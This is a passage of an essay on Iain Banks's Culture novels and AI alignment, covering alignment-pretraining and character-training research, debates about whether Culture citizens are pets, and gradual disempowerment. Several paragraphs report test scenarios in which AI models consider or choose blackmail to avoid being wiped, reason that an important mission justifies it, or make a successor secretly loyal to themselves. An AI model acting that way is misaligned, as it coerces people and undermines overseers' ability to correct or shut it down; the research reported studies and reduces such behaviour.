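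AI companies currently aim for something quite different. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its model Claude to follow the company's constitution, a document setting out the character it wants Claude to have. In one experiment, the researchers wrote training examples in which an AI could reach its goal by cheating, and tried giving Claude various instructions while it composed the answers. The most effective instruction was to argue loudly against rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans.

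They also print a trained model's reasoning from a fictional test. The model learns that a man is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. It considers blackmail but rejects it and lets the wipe go ahead, reasoning that it should "accept legitimate oversight decisions even when they conflict with my preferences". Nobody in the Culture novels seems to expect a Mind to defer in this way.

An AI that accepts correction has its own danger, because it is only as good as whoever corrects it. The Culture's founders were trying to escape from states and companies, which are the most likely to control a real superintelligence. Banks could give his machines the final say because he also chose their values.

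### Would more stories like Banks's help?

A couple of people told Boris the Brave that the world needs more fiction about good superintelligences, like the Culture books. One reason to want such fiction is that language models learn from human writing, in which fictional AIs often go mad or turn on their makers. Training on these stories may teach a model that an AI is supposed to behave that way. *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* describes Silverbook's attempt to counter this by generating 5,000 novels about a friendly, helpful AI for use as training text.

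The best test of the general idea so far is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). It compared four versions of a fairly small language model, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most writing about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about one per cent of synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other.

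They then gave each model thousands of scenarios in which it had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as making its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. They had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios and held back another 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column shows results on the matched scenarios after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

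| What the model read | Matched questions | Held-back questions | Matched, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Adding documents about good AIs made a very large difference, much larger than removing the ones about bad AIs, and the difference persisted through later training. It lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. The third row is strange because the model trained on extra stories of bad AIs ended up better behaved than the one that wasn't, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. When the researchers added the same kind of material only near the end of the initial training, the model stayed worse.

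However, the models only answered multiple-choice questions, and they were far too weak to carry out a long deception. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance, and their assistant training was simpler than what the leading companies use.

The appendix contains a more awkward finding for admirers of Banks. Most of the successful documents resembled short articles about how an AI acts in a particular dilemma. Long stories, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well. Most of a story's words describe scenery, plot and other characters, and a small model may not generalize from a kind companion on a raft to a decision about its own successor. The short articles also looked more like the test. Another set of stories, about a virtuous being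 identified only by a special symbol, helped somewhat when the researchers told the model that it was that being. *Special Persona Training*, a progress report on that project, calls the first results "mildly positive".

Kutasov and colleagues got better results with fiction. They added about 12,000 stories to documents on Claude's constitution and measured how often the model resorted to blackmail and other misconduct in invented workplace scenarios. The stories cut the rates by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, though many were about ordinary events such as a difficult conversation. A large set of documents and stories together reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories may have worked because they described the AI's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions, but the researchers say they don't know which element matters. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI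 advised a user on an ethical dilemma, was more efficient, reducing average misconduct in a related experiment from 22 per cent to about 1.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 never resort to blackmail in this test, but it still describes fully aligning highly intelligent AI as an unsolved problem.

Banks's novels would make odd training material for this purpose. In *The Player of Games*, a drone blackmails Gurgeh on behalf of a benevolent civilisation, and a cruel empire eventually falls as a result. The untrained models that chose blackmail in Anthropic's test often used similar reasoning. One described its plan as ethically grey but went ahead because its mission was so important.

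## Are the people of the Culture pets?

Banks was the first to compare the Culture's people to pets. He described the humans and drones aboard starships as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites" because the ships can fly without them. Drones are machines too, so he was separating the Minds from everyone else rather than machines from humans. He was also writing only about ships. Most citizens live on Orbitals, where much of the Hub's work is looking after the residents, although Banks never suggests that a Hub needs them.

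People who call the Culture's humans pets may mean that they depend on the Minds, that they have no real influence, or that their lives have no purpose. These complaints often appear together, but someone can depend on others and still have influence, or have influence and still feel useless.

### Horza and dependence

Banks gave the case against the Culture to Horza, the hero of the first novel, *Consider Phlebas*. Horza spies for the Idirans in their war with the Culture. SelfAwarePatterns' *A reread of Consider Phlebas* (2025) explains that he doesn't share their religion but joins them because the Culture's dependence on machines repels him and he is sure that the machines will eventually turn on biological life. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) quotes a prediction from the novel that the Minds will one day notice "how wasteful and inefficient" the Culture's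 humans are.

Horza claims to be on the side of life. The New York Public Library's book-club post *December Reader's Den* (2014) raises the possibility that the Culture has the better claim, since the Idirans started a war of conquest and the Culture evacuates an Orbital before destroying it. Horza kills a friendly AI that is in his way, and he regards a drone that saved his life as just a machine.

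His prediction also fails, since the Minds never dispose of the humans, but that was Banks's choice as the author. The humans do depend on the Minds, though that alone isn't very damning. Anyone who lives in space relies on machinery, and most people on Earth couldn't replace the farmers and power stations that keep them alive. But farmers need customers, and the Minds don't seem to need anything from humans.

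Banks derives the Culture's internal socialism from the mutual dependence of people in space habitats. His theory is awkward to apply to the novels, because by then humans depend on the Minds but the Minds no longer depend on them. The humans' security now rests on the Minds' goodwill, and they would have very little to bargain with if it failed, which can worry even a reader who does not share Horza's hatred of machines.

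### What the Idiran War vote shows

Boris the Brave complains in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* that the Minds have deliberately deprived humans of any real influence. When Minton Beddoes made a similar complaint in her interview with Musk for The Economist, he answered that people had agency "in their small way".

The best evidence against the complaint is the vote on whether to fight the Idirans. *Why the Culture Wins* (Heath, 2017) puts the war's toll at 851.4 billion casualties and more than 91 million ships. The ships and habitats that voted against fighting left as the Peace faction. According to Banks, the faction still has millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals and whole star systems outside the main Culture. Many of its people refuse to return unless the Culture renounces the future use of force.

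That secession is enormous. By Banks's figures, two hundred full Orbitals could hold ten trillion people, a third of the Culture's population, although many Orbitals are unfinished. People who can leave with so much of their society over a disagreement have a power that pets lack.

Leaving is harder for individuals who want to join another civilisation. Banks says that they lose access to the Culture's technology, and that Contact supervises their arrival to make sure they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals. This seems reasonable for the would-be emperors Banks has in mind, but it means that Minds can go on watching someone who has renounced them.

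We also can't tell from the vote how much the Minds influenced it. A Hub can't outvote billions of residents, but it may be able to persuade them, since it answers their questions and runs the network on which they debate. Banks doesn't say what the Minds argued before the war, or whether any habitat voted against its Hub's advice. Special Circumstances steered Gurgeh even though he knew he was being blackmailed, so a Mind could probably persuade people who had no reason to be suspicious.

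The split at least rules out the simplest kind of manipulation, because there would have been no Peace faction if the Minds had all wanted war and could get any result they liked. But Minds disagree with one another, and a similar split would have appeared if each population had simply followed its own Mind. The citizens clearly had the right to decide, and to leave if they lost, but it is much harder to say how independently they used it.

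### Do contented citizens prove hidden control?

*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* treats the similarity of the Culture's citizens as evidence that they are manipulated. Gurgeh is supposed to be unusual, but people as competitive and solitary as he is are common on Earth, and he still shares nearly all the Culture's values. Boris the Brave sees no sociopaths, and says the Culture has to recruit an outsider when it needs one. Its subcultures and cults seem tame. He would expect far more variety from several humanoid species that outnumber the Earth's population by five orders of magnitude. (Thirty trillion is about 3,750 times the Earth's population, which is between three and four orders of magnitude, but his point still holds.) He concludes that the Minds must control the population, perhaps through very subtle propaganda but more probably through genetic changes.

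The birth rate is his best evidence. Most citizens choose to have only enough children to replace themselves. But with the Culture's technology, one fanatic could raise an army of clones, isolate them and teach them to do the same. Even if such people were very rare, their descendants should eventually outnumber everyone else. They haven't, so he thinks somebody must be stopping the fanatics.

Banks gives a less sinister explanation in the essay. By convention each person gives birth to one child, and the population grows slowly. If a parent mistreats a child, which includes denying it an education, people close to them may supervise its upbringing from then on, usually with a Mind's help and after a small democratic process. This would make it difficult to raise an isolated army of clones. So Boris the Brave may well be right that the Culture would stop the fanatic, but it could do so openly.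 A reader commenting on Heath's essay offers another possible explanation, arguing that a very fertile sect would take over only if its children kept its beliefs. If they preferred the Culture's ordinary life, the sect would keep losing members.

Much of the argument about uniformity relies on what the novels don't show. They mostly follow people on the Culture's fringes and show few of the trillions who stay at home. The essay mentions murderers, violent people and megalomaniacs. The Culture diverts most of the megalomaniacs into elaborate games, some leave, and Special Circumstances employs a few. Boris the Brave accepts general claims about the Culture only if events in the books confirm them, so he might dismiss this. By the same standard, he should be careful about claiming that the Culture has no sociopaths. One of his readers remembers two groups in *Look to Windward* that argued for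 centuries over a huge cable-car project.

Still, the suspicion has some basis. Virtually every citizen is genetically engineered in every cell. The changes Banks lists mostly concern health, senses, pleasure and a significant, though not immense, increase in intelligence, and none of them makes people obedient. But he thought humans would probably have to alter their genes to build even a modest utopia. If the Culture's founders made people less aggressive, their descendants would be content partly by design. Whether this would amount to control depends on who chose it and whether people could reverse it, and Banks leaves both open.

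### Ziller's question

Ziller, the composer in *Look to Windward* whose premiere sets off the scramble for tickets, raises the complaint about purpose directly with a Mind. Iowa City Public Library's *Look to windward* describes him as an exile from Chel living on an Orbital of about 50 billion people. A reader commenting under *Amputation of Destiny* recalls Ziller asking whether the Mind could write symphonies as beautiful as his. In the reader's account, the Mind says it could, but that this takes nothing away from his achievement, and compares composing to climbing a mountain when one could take a helicopter.

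This answer is good but incomplete. People still play chess although computers can beat them all, and the residents who bargained for seats at Ziller's concert evidently cared who had written the music. But a mountaineer's climb is worthwhile mainly to the mountaineer and perhaps some admirers. Somebody who wants to cure a disease cares about the patient, and if a Mind can cure the patient sooner, insisting on doing it without the Mind would be rather selfish.

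Heath thinks that Horza, too, really wants meaning, and that this desire underlies his complaints about machines. The Idirans are fanatics, but their actions matter to them, while little seems to matter in the Culture, which turns everything into a joke. Heath argues that once nobody has to work, every activity becomes a hobby. Hobbies are fun, but they can't give meaning to a life, because stopping would make no difference. In his view, Contact's missions fill this gap by giving the Culture the cause of making other societies more like itself.

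Heath seems too hard on optional activities. Friendship is optional, but abandoning a friend makes a great difference to that friend, and Banks's citizens usually live in large, loose family groups where they matter to plenty of people. Heath is more convincing about work that serves strangers, and Banks largely agrees with him there. Banks writes that people in the Culture would find it "a slightly empty existence" merely to enjoy themselves, and need Contact's good works to feel useful "vicariously". Contact is a very small part of the Culture, so most citizens feel useful only through other people's work.

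### The extra lion

Yudkowsky develops the complaint about purpose furthest. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he calls Banks the writer to beat on utopias, but his first criticism is that life in the Culture isn't challenging enough. Its games are very complicated but have no lasting consequences, and when people want something, a Mind provides it instead of telling them to work it out for themselves. People live for four centuries and die without having become any smarter.

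Yudkowsky thinks the main problem with the Culture is the same as in C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children supposedly help to save Narnia from the White Witch, but the lion Aslan raises the army and defeats her, so the children contribute little. Yudkowsky says the story "has an extra lion" and would make more sense without Aslan. He thinks the Minds play the same part in the Culture.

He then considers the reply that only the Minds' meddling is wrong, so laws against manipulating people would solve the problem. He asks readers whether they would prefer to have the same health, lifespan, wealth and freedom without any Minds around. If they object that the Culture couldn't have its wealth without the Minds, they are treating the Minds as a necessary evil. On this view, even a Mind that never lied to anybody would take over the role of main character.

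*Consider Phlebas* calls the Culture's good works the "sole justification" for its comfortable life. Yudkowsky replies that if the citizens' lives are good enough, they don't need any further justification, and if they aren't, the lives should change. Relieving suffering can't provide a lasting purpose either, because one day there may be no victims left. Until then, humans need to be needed, but the Minds could do the work better and faster, which makes the humans' roles a kind of charity.

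His solution is either to keep superintelligences out of humans' way or to create people who don't mind being overshadowed. For people already alive, he prefers the first. He would begin with a very powerful AI that its makers know has no experiences and isn't a person. Humans could then become more intelligent at whatever pace was good for them, perhaps growing into Minds themselves, and decide later what other minds to create. He is also cautious because creating a new kind of sentient being can't be undone, and he doesn't think he has the right to do it on everyone's behalf.

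The best reply among the comments is a simple one: "I will not be the main character of the story anyway". Nearly everyone on Earth already lives among people who are cleverer, stronger or more important, and most don't find their lives meaningless. Yudkowsky could answer that an ordinary nurse is still needed even though better nurses exist, because there aren't enough of them. The Culture has no such shortage of Minds, so the comparison only partly holds.

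Another commenter, Zubon, points out that Yudkowsky's plan may only postpone the problem. If people can grow into Minds, somebody will want to do it immediately and become the new lion. Yudkowsky suggests separating people who grow too fast, or slowing down their experience of time so others can keep up. A later commenter objects that this would divide society by speed, and those who started ahead would stay ahead. It would also require somebody powerful to enforce the speed limit.

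Other objections are more practical. One reader argues that the Minds are more than a luxury, because people need them as protection against other people who want power. Someone else points out that we call a plumber when a tap breaks without mourning our lost self-reliance. But we might mourn it if the plumber could also do our jobs, and even bring up our children better than we could.

Yudkowsky's alternative also doesn't fully solve the problem he describes. If an unfeeling machine can cure every disease, doctors are as unnecessary as they would be with a kind Mind. The machine has to hold back to leave people something important to do, and a Mind could do that too. His plan does avoid placing a superior person above everyone, and it gives people a chance to grow. When a commenter complained that he was only stating his intuitions, he replied that he didn't know what other kind of argument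 there could be about what people ultimately value. That seems fair, but it also means that a reader who is happy to climb mountains when a helicopter could fly them to the top isn't making a mistake.

The complaint about purpose is therefore a strong objection to the Culture's official justification for itself. It is a weaker objection to the lives of the Culture's citizens, because their friends and children may need them even though Contact doesn't need most of them.

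### Musk's Labradors

Musk has used the pet comparison as both a warning and a comfort. The warning dates from March 2015, when StarTalk's *Sunday* (2015) announced his conversation with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. In StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, he says that superintelligence may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that if an AI began improving itself rapidly, humans would be like a pet Labrador "if we're lucky". The transcript doesn't label the speakers, but Motherboard's *Elon Musk on Superintelligent Robots* also attributes the line to him.

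Minton Beddoes reminded him of it in July 2026, during the interview for The Economist. "Well, Labradors are pretty happy creatures," he answered.

Musk's view has changed less than it seems. In 2015 he already saw becoming a Labrador as the lucky outcome, and in 2026 he still said there was some risk of a worse one. The main change is in how he feels about the lucky outcome. He also used to be more suspicious of happiness as a goal for AI. He told Tyson that people should be very careful about telling a superintelligence to make humans happy, since it might kill the unhappy ones, or capture everybody and inject dopamine and serotonin into their brains. The goal he gave Minton Beddoes is better because the AI would care about humanity as well as want it to be happy.

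The Culture's people can already produce such chemicals with their drug glands, but unlike in Musk's nightmare, they decide when to start and stop. A Labrador may be very happy, but its owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and when it goes to the vet. Culture citizens make the equivalent decisions themselves, and as Jacobs notes in The New Atlantis, they can even tell a Mind to stop listening. Musk's answer shows that a pet can have a good life, but it doesn't do much to address Minton Beddoes's complaint, which was about agency.

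### When institutions stop needing people

Real societies could lose their agency without building a Mind. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed humans to keep them running. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests. People might keep their votes but have less influence over politics, because the money and arguments that shape it would increasingly come from AI systems. Losses of influence in one area would worsen losses in the others, and people might eventually be unable to reverse them, even if no AI ever rebelled.

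This is Horza's worry about dependence, but it doesn't require the machines to be evil, and it applies before anything like the Culture exists. People living on the government cheques that Musk proposes would depend on whoever controlled the AI and the treasury, much as the Culture's citizens depend on the Minds, but they would have no particular reason to expect the same kindness.

The argument doesn't show that people who aren't needed must lose their influence. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. But retired people also own property and live among workers who expect to retire. A whole population without economically useful work would have fewer such allies. It would need legal rights and part ownership of the machines, which would be much easier to secure while companies and governments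 still needed people's labour.
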